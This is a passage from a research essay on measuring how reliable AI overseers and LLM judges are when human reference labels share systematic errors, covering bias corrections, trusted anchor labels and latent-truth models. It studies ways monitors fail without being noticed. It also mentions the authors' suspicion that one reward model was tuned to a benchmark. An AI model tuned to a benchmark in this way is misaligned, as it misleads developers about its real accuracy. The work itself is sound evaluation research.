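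The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the finding that errors converge as models improve. If 4% of answer keys are wrong, they can account for at most a tenth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to four-tenths for one that scores 90%. On items with wrong keys, accurate models would agree on the right answer, and the study would count their agreement as a shared error. This would produce some convergence even if the models' real mistakes were unrelated.

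There is good evidence that shared corrections happen. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) inspected by hand every error that leading models made on a set of benchmarks, and corrected or removed the faulty items. Faulty items had caused at least three-quarters of the apparent errors on eight of 14 benchmarks. On one, the average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9 after correction. But faulty items had caused none of the errors on two others, so how often this happens depends heavily on the dataset.

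There is also evidence of shared mistakes. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 graduate-level science questions whose answers two independent experts had confirmed. On these six, weak models seem to have guessed, while strong ones settled on the same plausible wrong answer. In Kohli's study, many of the 51 items on which all nine judges failed were contested, and on average 35% of the human annotators had given the panel's answer. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes, which is harder to attribute to errors in the labels.

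### Has anyone measured the overlap directly?

In Section 2, b was the share of items on which both the overseer and the label are wrong. Two of the audits come close to measuring b, because they measure how often models agree with labels that look wrong. On the preference items that Land and Bikel flagged, most reward models agreed with the suspect label about 38% of the time, but one, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, did so 78% of the time. Land and Bikel suspect that this model was trained on related data or that its developers tuned it to the benchmark, but they couldn't check. In the running example, two overseers that repeated 78% of the label errors would outvote three of type A. In the HH-RLHF audit, three models agreed with the wrong label on 17% to 27% of the errors that Gemini had confirmed.

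The true overlap between models' errors and label errors could be much higher than these audits suggest. Most models reject most of the wrong labels, but the way the audits found those labels made this result likely. Land and Bikel flagged labels because strong models rejected them, and a model confirmed the errors in HH-RLHF. If strong models share a mistake with the labels, they match the label, and the item looks fine. Inspecting models' errors by hand has the same flaw as discrepant analysis, since nobody looks at the items on which model and label agree.

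A better study would start from a random sample of items, including those on which overseers and labels agree. Experts would judge each item without seeing the label or the overseer's verdict, ideally with better information than the original labellers had. Comparing the three verdicts would give the overseer's error rate, the labels' error rate and b. The sample would have to be fairly large, because only items with wrong labels provide evidence about overlap. If 10% of labels are wrong, 1,000 items would give about 100 such cases, enough to estimate to within about ten percentage points the share that an overseer repeats.

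Researchers could also use tasks with a reliable check, such as code with thorough tests or proofs that a computer can verify. They would collect labels from people who don't have access to the check, then score both the people and the overseers against it. This would be cheaper than hiring experts, but the results might not apply to questions about tone, safety or medical advice, where no such check exists. Researchers also know the correct answer when they plant false labels, as Lee and colleagues did. This method shows whether an overseer will follow a wrong label it is given, but not whether it already shares the mistakes that people make on their own.

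None of the studies above drew a random sample and judged it independently of both the labels and the models. They show that labels are often wrong in systematic ways and that overseers often disagree with the same labels, but they do not measure b.

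## Can a small set of trusted labels break the circle?

Developers could avoid the faulty reference labels by scoring overseers on an anchor set, a small set of items whose labels come from a source believed not to share their errors. In the running example, A would be right on about 95 of 100 randomly chosen anchor items and B on about 88. Weights based on those figures would let two As outvote a B. With only 100 items, the scores would vary somewhat by chance, but A would score higher than B about 95% of the time.

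Trusted labels break the circle if developers can get them. They are expensive, but statisticians have developed methods for combining a few of them with many automated verdicts. Most of these methods estimate an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are acceptable.

### Two ways to correct an average

The Rogan-Gladen estimator dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen proposed it for disease screening. It is the correction from Section 1, applied here to the share of answers that an overseer passes, p. The labelled items give the overseer's sensitivity (now the share of good answers it passes) and its specificity (the share of bad answers it fails). Solving the equation in Section 1 for the true share of good answers, θ, gives

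θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) work through an example from a study in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In separate validation data, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and was negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people, which gives a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. The corrected rate is (0.053 + 0.969 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.969 − 1), or 2.4%. But its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mainly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people.

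Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, doesn't need the overseer's error rates. It takes the overseer's mean score on a large unlabelled set and adds the average gap between label and overseer on a small labelled set:

estimate = mean overseer score + mean of (label − overseer score)

If the overseer is five points too generous on average, the gap is −5 points and cancels the excess. In expectation, the overseer's mean is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the mean label. This works however bad the overseer is, as long as the labelled items are a random sample and developers haven't tuned the overseer on them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if they have, the overseer's errors on those items will look too small and the confidence interval will be too narrow.

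### Both corrections return the average label

To see what happens when the labels are wrong, suppose that the 1,000 items are answers and that 600 of them are good. The labellers pass all 600, plus the 100 mislabelled answers, which are bad. The true pass rate is then 60%, but the labels put it at 70%. Suppose also that each overseer's other errors fall evenly on good and bad answers. Leaving sampling error aside, the two methods give identical results:

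| | Raw pass rate | Corrected with reference labels | Corrected with trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 59.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Type B | 69.4% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

A's raw figure was one point off, and correcting it with the reference labels puts it ten points off. A fails 95 of the bad answers that the labellers passed. The labels count these as good answers that A missed, so A's sensitivity appears to be only 82%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula raises the pass rate to compensate for the apparent misses. Prediction-powered inference adds the same 11 points, which it calculates as the average gap between the labels and A's verdicts.

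The corrected figure is the same whichever overseer is used. The equation behind the Rogan-Gladen formula holds for any set of yes-or-no labels, right or wrong, so solving it always gives the share of items that pass according to those labels. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* points out that the Rogan-Gladen method needs unbiased estimates of a test's accuracy. Labels with systematic errors can't provide them.

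Statisticians acknowledge this. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive both methods side by side and define their target as the mean human label. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use estimated judge error rates to certify that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They warn that any bias in the human labels carries over to the certificate, and that "statistical validity should not be conflated with objective moral correctness".

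With trusted labels, both methods recover the true 60% even from B's verdicts, but they correct only the average. B still passes the 100 bad answers, so the corrected average doesn't help developers who use individual verdicts as rewards or filters.

### How many trusted labels do the corrections save?

PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, gives the overseer's verdicts less weight when they are uninformative. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the trusted labels alone. If the unlabelled set is very large, each trusted label combined with the verdicts gives as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) trusted labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the trusted labels. In the example above, that is about 5 labels with A's verdicts and about 2.4 with B's.

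Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than this when scores are yes-or-no and items are sampled at random. They also prove that if the overseer is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half. In that case, no correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

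The limit is so tight because an overseer that is right no more often than the model can't provide much information about which answers are wrong. An overseer could match the model's accuracy just by passing every answer. If the model is right 90% of the time and the overseer has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 100 trusted labels combined with unlimited overseer verdicts are worth about 164 trusted labels alone.

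The limit doesn't apply to A and B because the model they evaluate is right only 60% of the time. If an overseer makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues are mostly concerned with new models, which may well be better than any available judge.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found that a trusted label combined with a judge model's verdicts was worth less than two trusted labels used alone, unless a leading model judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The same was true when GPT-4 was the judge on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts made each trusted label worth more, but still less than two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

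The Rogan-Gladen method can require more trusted labels than grading by hand. Choi and colleagues tested it in October 2026 with eight models judging one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It saved trusted labels in only 6 of 56 pairings, even assuming that automated verdicts were free and unlimited. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but measuring its error rates would have taken four times as many labels as grading a sample of GPT-5.5's answers by hand. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging the small Llama-3.1-8B, saved about 31%. On a test with images, no pairing saved any. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, so it is usually the better choice.

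### What if the overseer's error rates are uncertain?

Developers can save labels by measuring an overseer's error rates once and reusing them for every model it judges. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that correcting with these shared rates can make a comparison between models less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. On the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's judgments put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points.

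Fiedler used the benchmark's answer key as the truth, so the labels did not cause the error. The problem was that Mistral Large distinguished right answers from wrong ones better for Qwen than for Gemma. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The formula divides by this number, so a small value greatly magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, got the sign of the difference right. It put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, but its interval (5.9 to 23.7) missed the true difference.

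Another approach restricts the judge's error rates to plausible ranges. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) compute these ranges from the labelled data, then estimate the error rates within them together with the model's failure rate. On tests of toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Estimating separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

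Shen and colleagues also show that fixing the assumed error rates at the wrong values biases the estimate, and that adding more data does not remove the bias. Faulty labels would cause the same problem, because the range for A's sensitivity would centre on its apparent 82% rather than its true 95%.

### Can known human error be corrected?

The reference labels needn't be perfect if developers know how often the labellers err. The correction by Choi and colleagues from Section 2 uses those error rates, and it can be applied to a pass rate from human labels alone by treating the labellers as the overseer. In the example, the labellers pass every good answer and fail 75% of the bad ones, so their sensitivity is 1 and their specificity is 0.75. The Rogan-Gladen formula then corrects their 70% pass rate to (0.70 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.75 = 60%, which is the true rate.

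Correcting the overseer's measured error rates is harder. Choi and colleagues do it by assuming that human and overseer errors are conditionally independent. Under that assumption, the labellers catch 75% of the bad answers that the overseer passes, just as they catch 75% of all bad answers. Overseer A passes 15 answers that the labellers fail. Dividing 15 by 0.75 gives 20 bad answers passed out of 400, or 5%, which is correct.

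B passes only 6 answers that the labellers fail, so the same calculation gives 8 bad answers passed, or 2%. B actually passes 106, because the labellers never catch the 100 bad answers that both they and B pass. In this case the mistake can be detected from the totals. B passes 694 answers in all, so if only 8 were bad, 686 would have to be good, but there are only 600 good answers.

With a less extreme overseer, there would be no such warning. Suppose one repeats only 40 of the label errors, passes 6 other bad answers and fails 48 good ones. The calculation puts its sensitivity at 98% and the share of bad answers it passes at 2%. Both figures look believable, but the true values are 92% and 11.5%.

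Conditional independence is enough to make the correction work, but it isn't necessary. The correction could also account for shared errors if we knew how often humans and the overseer err together. That frequency is the quantity b from Section 2, which the studies in Section 3 didn't measure. The correction also needs the human error rates. Choi and colleagues suggest estimating them from adjudicated examples, which again requires a trusted source.

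### Where could trusted labels come from?

The obvious source of trusted labels is experts who know something the labellers didn't, like the physicians who adapted medical grading criteria to Japan for Hisada and colleagues. But experts can also be wrong, and two physicians in that study disagreed on about a quarter of the criteria. The researchers also knew where to look because they knew in advance that national differences might matter, whereas the most important label errors may be ones that even experts don't suspect.

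Developers can instead plant errors, so that they know the right verdict. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

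It is unclear how well such results carry over to natural errors. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught nearly everything, and the final set sampled all categories of error evenly, although real papers may contain far more of some than others. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on planted contradictions written by a language model, notes that unnatural wording may make them easier to spot than genuine mistakes. Real errors in published papers have already got past the authors and often past human reviewers.

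A deeper limitation for the circularity problem is that people can plant only errors they recognise as errors. A labeller who believes that the American blood-pressure stages apply in Japan would never plant that mistake, because they think it is correct. Planted errors can reveal carelessness or a lack of skill in both overseers and labellers, and can supply error rates for the corrections above, but they are much less likely to reveal a misconception that everyone involved shares.

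Mechanical checks avoid shared misconceptions about the answer itself. A proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof, and running code shows what it outputs. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tools help by planting 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it had the same instructions and could also run code. For mathematical errors, the figure rose from 55% to 71%. For general problems, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the main text, it was 58% without tools and 56% with them.

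Zubeldia and colleagues also used mechanical checks to label the reviewers' complaints about unaltered papers. When a reviewer complained about a number, GPT-4.1 turned the complaint into a calculation, a second call confirmed that the figures appeared in the paper, and Python ran the calculation. The calculation is reliable, but a model still has to choose the right one. A proof checker has the same weakness, since a valid proof doesn't help if the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. As Section 3 noted, no such check exists for questions of tone or safety.

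Sometimes the right verdict becomes known later, as when a forecast comes true or fails, or a newspaper prints a correction. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) uses published corrections to study the kinds of factual error people make and test whether language models can detect them. These errors are real, and someone had evidence against them that the writer lacked or overlooked. But corrections cover only the errors that somebody noticed and a publisher admitted, and they provide little information about text that was right. In the running example, A would score 95% and B zero on a test made up only of discovered label errors, although B is right on 88.2% of all items.

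None of these sources covers every item. If none covers the items that matter, developers may have to train the overseer on easier tasks with reliable labels and hope that what it learns carries over to the harder ones.

### Which items should experts re-label?

Experts find label errors faster if developers send them the right items. One option is to send those on which two overseers disagree. How well this works depends on which overseers they are:

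| | Items sent to experts | Label errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| One A and one B disagree | about 156 | 95 |
| Two As disagree | 95 | about 10 |
| Two Bs disagree | about 35 | 0 |
| Random sample | 100 | about 10 |

When A and B disagree, the label is wrong about 61% of the time. A rejects 95 of the 100 wrong labels, and B accepts them all. Disagreements between two As are no better than a random sample for finding label errors, because the As' errors are unrelated to the labels' errors. The items on which both As reject the label are far more useful. There are about 92 of these, and about 90 are mislabelled.

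Two Bs are useless for this purpose because they disagree only when one of them makes an error of its own, and the label is right on all of those items.

Developers don't know in advance whether their overseers are like A or like B, so they also need a random sample. Even 30 random items would contain at least one of the label errors about 96% of the time. A hundred would contain about ten errors. B would repeat all of them and A would probably repeat at most one, so the sample would give strong evidence of which overseer shares the labellers' mistake.

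A mixed strategy can combine the advantages of both methods. Suppose experts re-label 50 of the 156 items on which A and B disagree and 50 of the 844 on which they agree. They should find about 30 label errors in the first group and probably none or one in the second. Pooling the results would give an error rate of 31%. Weighting each group by its share of all items gives the correct 10% on average, with less than half the standard error from a random sample of 100 items. With two Bs, the weighted estimate would still be right on average, but experts could find label errors only among the 50 items on which the two agreed.

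The way trusted labels are divided among groups of answers affects the error of an audit. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits with 200 trusted labels. Giving each group the same number of labels produced a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Giving larger groups more labels reduced it to 2.46. A simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence reduced the error only slightly when larger groups got more labels, and increased it when every group got the same number. Grouping may help even less with shared misconceptions, since a model can be confident and wrong.

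Finding a few errors can also show experts where to look for more. If all ten errors in a random sample of 100 concern Japanese medical guidelines, experts can re-label the remaining items of that kind. In the running example, that would take about 90 more labels and would correct every error in the set. Rarer errors are much harder to find this way. If only 1% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain about one error and often none, which is too few to show a pattern.

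## Can the true labels be inferred from the overseers' votes?

Trusted labels are scarce, so it would help if developers could manage without them. A latent-truth model treats the true label as unobserved and infers it from the overseers' votes. The best guess at the true labels depends on which overseers are accurate, which can't be measured without the true labels, so the model estimates the labels and the overseers' accuracy together.

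The standard version of this problem comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records when the correct record is unknown. They studied five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, as Walter and Irwig describe in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (1988). The anaesthetists sometimes disagreed, and no later test could show who was right.

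### How the model works

Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of probabilities μ(t, c) that the rater records class c when the true class is t. For a yes-or-no overseer, the table contains only the sensitivity, the specificity and their complements. The model assumes that a rater's table is the same for every item, and that the raters are conditionally independent. If w(t) is the share of items whose true class is t, the probability of seeing the votes x₁, x₂, …, xₘ from m raters on one item is

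P(votes) = sum over t of w(t) × μ₁(t, x₁) × μ₂(t, x₂) × … × μₘ(t, xₘ)

Multiplying this over all items gives the likelihood of the whole dataset. Fitting the model means finding the shares and tables that maximise it. No simple formula gives them, so Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two easy steps.

The expectation step takes the current tables as correct and calculates the probability q(t) that each item belongs to class t:

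q(t) = w(t) × μ₁(t, x₁) × … × μₘ(t, xₘ) / P(votes)

The maximisation step takes these probabilities as correct and re-estimates the tables and shares:

μᵢ(t, c) = (sum of q(t) over items on which rater i voted c) / (sum of q(t) over all items)

w(t) = average of q(t) over all items

This is ordinary counting, except that an item with an 80% chance of being a "yes" counts as 0.8 of a "yes" and 0.2 of a "no". The first round needs a starting guess, often the majority vote.

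### One round on the running example

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) analyses a simpler version in which each rater has a single accuracy p, whichever answer is correct, and the two answers are equally likely before any votes are seen. These assumptions make the running example easy to work through.

With two As and one B, all three agree on about 796 of the 1,000 items. The two As outvote B on about 109, and B and one A outvote the other A on about 95. Treating the majority vote as the truth gives an estimated accuracy of 95.3% for each A and 89.1% for B.

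These accuracies then give a probability for each item. Where both As say "yes" and B says "no", the odds of "yes" are

(0.9525 / 0.0475)² × (0.1087 / 0.8913) ≈ 49

so the As' answer has a probability of about 98%. Where the As disagree, their votes cancel and B's answer has a probability of 89%. Recounting with these probabilities changes the estimates to 95.0% and 88.3%, and further rounds settle on 95.0% and 88.2%, which are the true accuracies. Agreement with the reference labels had put B first, at 98.2% against 86.0%. The votes alone put the overseers in the right order.

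The estimates are exact because this panel satisfies the independence assumption. B's errors follow a pattern, but the As don't share it, so an error by B gives no information about theirs.

The final verdicts match those of an equal vote, with about 14 errors. The model helps more when poor raters outnumber good ones. Gao and Zhou construct a crowd in which most members guess at random. A majority vote keeps making errors however large this crowd becomes, while the model's error rate shrinks exponentially as the crowd grows.

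### Why the model needs three raters

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Walter and Irwig show by counting that yes-or-no votes from two raters can't identify the error rates. The five unknowns are two error rates for each rater and the share of items whose true label is "yes". The votes have four possible combinations, but only three of their frequencies are independent because all four add up to one. With three raters there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, and with four there are nine unknowns and 15 independent frequencies.

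The votes can supply more numbers than there are unknowns and still not determine a unique solution. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, cite a model with three classes and four yes-or-no raters that has 14 unknowns and 15 available numbers, yet infinitely many solutions fit equally well. For two classes and three raters, a theorem by Kruskal guarantees that the solution is unique except for which class gets which name, outside some exceptional cases. One such case is when a rater guesses at random, because that leaves only two informative raters.

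In the running example, the votes fit equally well if every inferred label is reversed, each A is right 5% of the time, and B is right 11.8% of the time. Allman and colleagues call this "label swapping". No number of votes can rule it out, so every method adds an assumption. Gao and Zhou choose the solution in which the raters' average accuracy is above one half. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, divide the raters into three groups and assume that, on average within each group, the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one.

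It is usually safe to assume that overseers are right on most items overall, but this may not hold for a subset of the items. B is right on 88.2% of all items but on none of the 100 mislabelled ones, and a model that gives each overseer a single accuracy can't represent that difference.

Walter and Irwig apply the method to three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that the first and third radiologists missed 24% and 25% of true cases and the second missed 36%. The second also had the highest estimated false-alarm rate (3.5%, against about 1% for the others). The estimates for missed cases are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points.

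Walter and Irwig point out that the second reader may have used different criteria, or that the other two may have made the same mistakes, so the second reader was not necessarily less skilled. Three raters provide exactly as many numbers as the model has unknowns, so none are left to check the independence assumption.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure" but admitted they didn't know how accurate its estimates were, as *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) notes. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the process can stop at a solution that is best only among those nearby. Zhang and colleagues solved this by starting EM from rough confusion matrices, which they get from how the votes of their three groups occur together. They prove that even one round then brings the error close to the lowest any method could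 achieve.

Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, derived how fast the lowest achievable error falls as raters are added. If each rater has a single accuracy p, whatever the true label, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the product of 2√(p(1 − p)) over all raters. A rater with 80% accuracy contributes a factor of 0.8, while one who guesses at random contributes a factor of 1 and so doesn't reduce the error. A rater who is right only 20% of the time is as useful as one at 80%, because their answers can be reversed. The error of a plain majority vote falls more slowly unless all raters are equally accurate.

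These guarantees all assume that the model is correct. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, made it possible to fit the model from pairs of raters, which takes less data than counting how three vote together. They still assumed conditional independence, though they called it "debatable". Gao and Zhou warn that majority voting works better when the assumptions fail. For example, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than a plain majority on Kohli's nine judges.

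### Relaxing the other assumptions

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items of a class as equally hard. GLAD, the model that Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gives each rater an ability α and each item an ease β, which is always positive. The probability of a correct vote is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

On a very hard item, β is close to zero and every rater is close to guessing. This assumption fits blurry photographs better than shared misconceptions, because a rater with positive ability is never more likely to be wrong than right, however hard the item, whereas B is always wrong on the mislabelled items. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also allows for guessing and for how sharply an item separates good raters from bad. It calls the results "consensus categories", a more cautious term than "true labels".

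MACE, which Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, deals with raters who don't try. It assumes that on each item, a rater either knows the answer and gives it, or ignores the item and picks a label by habit. The model estimates how often each rater ignores the item and which labels that rater then prefers. An overseer that passes nearly everything would look like a rater answering by habit, but B would not, because its wrong answers come from considering the item.

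Other models use the content of the items as well as the votes. They train a classifier while estimating the raters' accuracies, and its prediction for each item replaces the fixed share w(t) in the expectation step. The maximisation step then retrains the classifier on the new probabilities. This helps when items have few votes, because the classifier applies what it has learned from similar items. But if most of the overseers share a misconception, the classifier will learn it too, and its predictions will reinforce their mistaken votes.

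The judge-aware ranking model handles comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each evaluated model i a quality score sᵢ and each judge k a discrimination γₖ, with

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

A judge with a large γ reliably picks the better option even when the difference in quality is small, while one with γ near zero picks almost at random. Reversing the sign of every score and every γ would leave the probabilities of the judges' choices unchanged, which is a form of label swapping. Xu and colleagues rule this out by requiring every γ to be positive.

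Their simulations show why ignoring differences between judges is risky. When they treated all judges as equally reliable, the estimated scores stayed biased as the data grew, while the 95% confidence intervals narrowed and contained the true value less and less often. With the correct model, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The judge-aware model also assumes that the judges are conditionally independent, so shared errors could cause the same problem there.

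On real data, Xu and colleagues tested six weak judges and two they had picked out beforehand as strong. The strong judges received the highest values of γ, 3.5 and 2.9, while the lowest was 0.05. This is encouraging, but both strong judges come from the same developer, Moonshot AI, and shared habits could raise their γ much as skill would. Xu and colleagues interpret γ as discrimination relative to the ranking the model has learned, "not as a measure of objective correctness".

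### Ratings on small datasets

Many overseers give ratings on a scale, and developers may have only a few hundred rated items. A confusion matrix then has too many entries to estimate well. On a five-point scale it has 25 per judge, or 125 for a panel of five. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces this to five numbers per judge. Each item has a latent quality θ, and the probability that a judge gives it a rating of at least k is

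P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αθ − βₖ)))

The judge's discrimination α is how strongly its ratings depend on an item's quality θ, and the thresholds βₖ reflect how strict it is. A lenient judge and a strict one can therefore rate the same item differently and still support the same estimate of θ. AGORA pulls α towards zero for judges whose ratings carry little information.

Ahn tested the method with five judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models) on news summaries, chatbot replies and English–German translations. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and human ratings, for the full datasets and for random samples of 50 items.

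| | Items | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| Summaries | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Chatbot replies | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Chatbot replies | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| Translations | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| Translations | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

AGORA also did better than GLAD and MACE in every row. The differences are small but fairly consistent. On 60 other random panels of five judges, AGORA beat Dawid-Skene in 98% of cases on summaries and in all cases on chatbot replies when only 50 items were available.

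AGORA's gain over a plain average was larger when agreement among the judges was more uneven, which developers can measure without labels. Ahn made some panels very uneven by adding up to eight judges that rated at random. On summaries, the plain average's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. However, random judges are the easiest kind to detect because they agree with no other judge. Judges that share a misconception are harder to detect because they agree closely with one another.

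AGORA must also determine which end of its quality scale is good. It requires every α to be positive. As a safeguard, the software reverses the scale if the inferred qualities correlate negatively with the plain average of the panel's ratings, so that average determines the direction.

### When the consensus is wrong

A latent-truth model finds the hidden classes that best explain the raters' agreement. These classes are the true labels if the raters are conditionally independent given the true label, but they may instead reflect a misconception that several raters share, if that explains the agreement better.

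Replacing one of the As in the running example with a B shows this. With one A and two Bs, the fitted model puts each B's accuracy at 98.2% and A's at 85.7%. These figures almost exactly match the overseers' rates of agreement with the faulty labels, although the model was fitted without any labels. On 95 of the 100 mislabelled items, A gives the right answer, both Bs give the wrong one, and the model assigns the Bs' answer a probability of 99.8%.

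Developers might try adding the reference labels to the panel as if they were another rater. Whether this helps depends on the overseers:

| Panel | Estimated accuracies | True accuracies | Errors in the inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two As and one B | A 95.0%, B 88.2% | A 95.0%, B 88.2% | about 14 |
| One A and two Bs | A 85.7%, B 98.2% | A 95.0%, B 88.2% | about 102 |
| Two As and the reference labels | A 95.0%, labels 90.0% | A 95.0%, labels 90.0% | about 12 |
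| One A, one B and the reference labels | A 86.0%, B 98.2%, labels 100% | A 95.0%, B 88.2%, labels 90.0% | 100 |

With two As, the model correctly estimates that a tenth of the labels are wrong and identifies most of the wrong ones. With one A and one B, it estimates that the labels are perfect, because it treats B's agreement with them as independent confirmation.

Even in a panel of two As and two Bs, the solution with the highest likelihood still rates the Bs as more accurate, because they agree with each other on 96.5% of items and the As agree on only 90.5%. With three As and two Bs, the estimates are in the right order again. Developers don't know which kind of panel they have, so the method is safe only if they have some other reason to think the overseers' errors are unrelated, or can detect the dependence from the votes.

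A different problem arises when a question has no single right answer. Suppose A and B are two defensible standards for how blunt a chatbot should be, and the overseers vote exactly as before. The model's output is then also the same, with a "true" label for every item, often with a probability above 98%, and a low accuracy for whoever holds the minority standard. Those probabilities are calculated on the assumption that a right answer exists, so developers can't use them to check whether it does.

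### The labels return at validation

AGORA learns its weights without human labels, and Ahn chose the main panel and the settings without consulting them. But the evidence that AGORA works better than its rivals is its correlation with human ratings. Ahn also reports that the weights it gives to judges track how well each judge matches the human ratings, with average rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.82. One would expect this if AGORA identified accurate judges, but also if the humans and the favoured judges shared the same biases.

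Xu and colleagues validate their model in a similar way. On data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, the judge-aware ranking had a correlation of 0.9955 with the human ranking, against 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. They used no human ratings for the pool of six weak and two strong judges. Accounting for reliability raised that pool's rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference came from fitting the same judge-aware model to the complete data. This shows that the model can recover its own ranking from less data, which is useful but is little evidence that the ranking is right.

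How much this matters depends on whether the errors in the human ratings are random. If they are, AGORA's small lead is reasonable evidence that it is more accurate. If they are systematic and some judges share them, the comparison can favor a much less accurate method. In the running example, the labels inferred from one A and two Bs match 99.8% of the reference labels, and those inferred from two As and one B match 90.6%. A developer who validated the two panels against the reference labels would choose the first, which makes about 102 errors against the true labels instead of 14.

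## Can overseers be ranked without labels from how their votes vary together?

Dawid and Skene's method alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the overseers' accuracies. If the overseers' errors are independent given the true label, a more direct method can calculate their accuracies from how often each pair agrees. Two accurate overseers agree often because both are usually right, while an inaccurate one agrees less often with everyone.

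### Three voters are enough

If a "yes" vote counts as +1 and a "no" vote as −1, the product of two overseers' votes on an item is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Let m(i,j) be the average of this product over all items for overseers i and j. It equals 2a − 1, where a is the fraction of items on which they agree.

Suppose overseer i is right with probability p(i), whichever answer is correct. Multiplying its vote by the true label, also coded as +1 or −1, gives +1 when the overseer is right and −1 when it is wrong, so the average is 2p(i) − 1. When two overseers' votes are multiplied together, the true label cancels out because its square is always 1. If their errors are conditionally independent, this leaves

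m(i,j) = (2p(i) − 1)(2p(j) − 1)

As in Section 5, two overseers aren't enough. A third, k, gives three equations with three unknowns, and solving them for i gives

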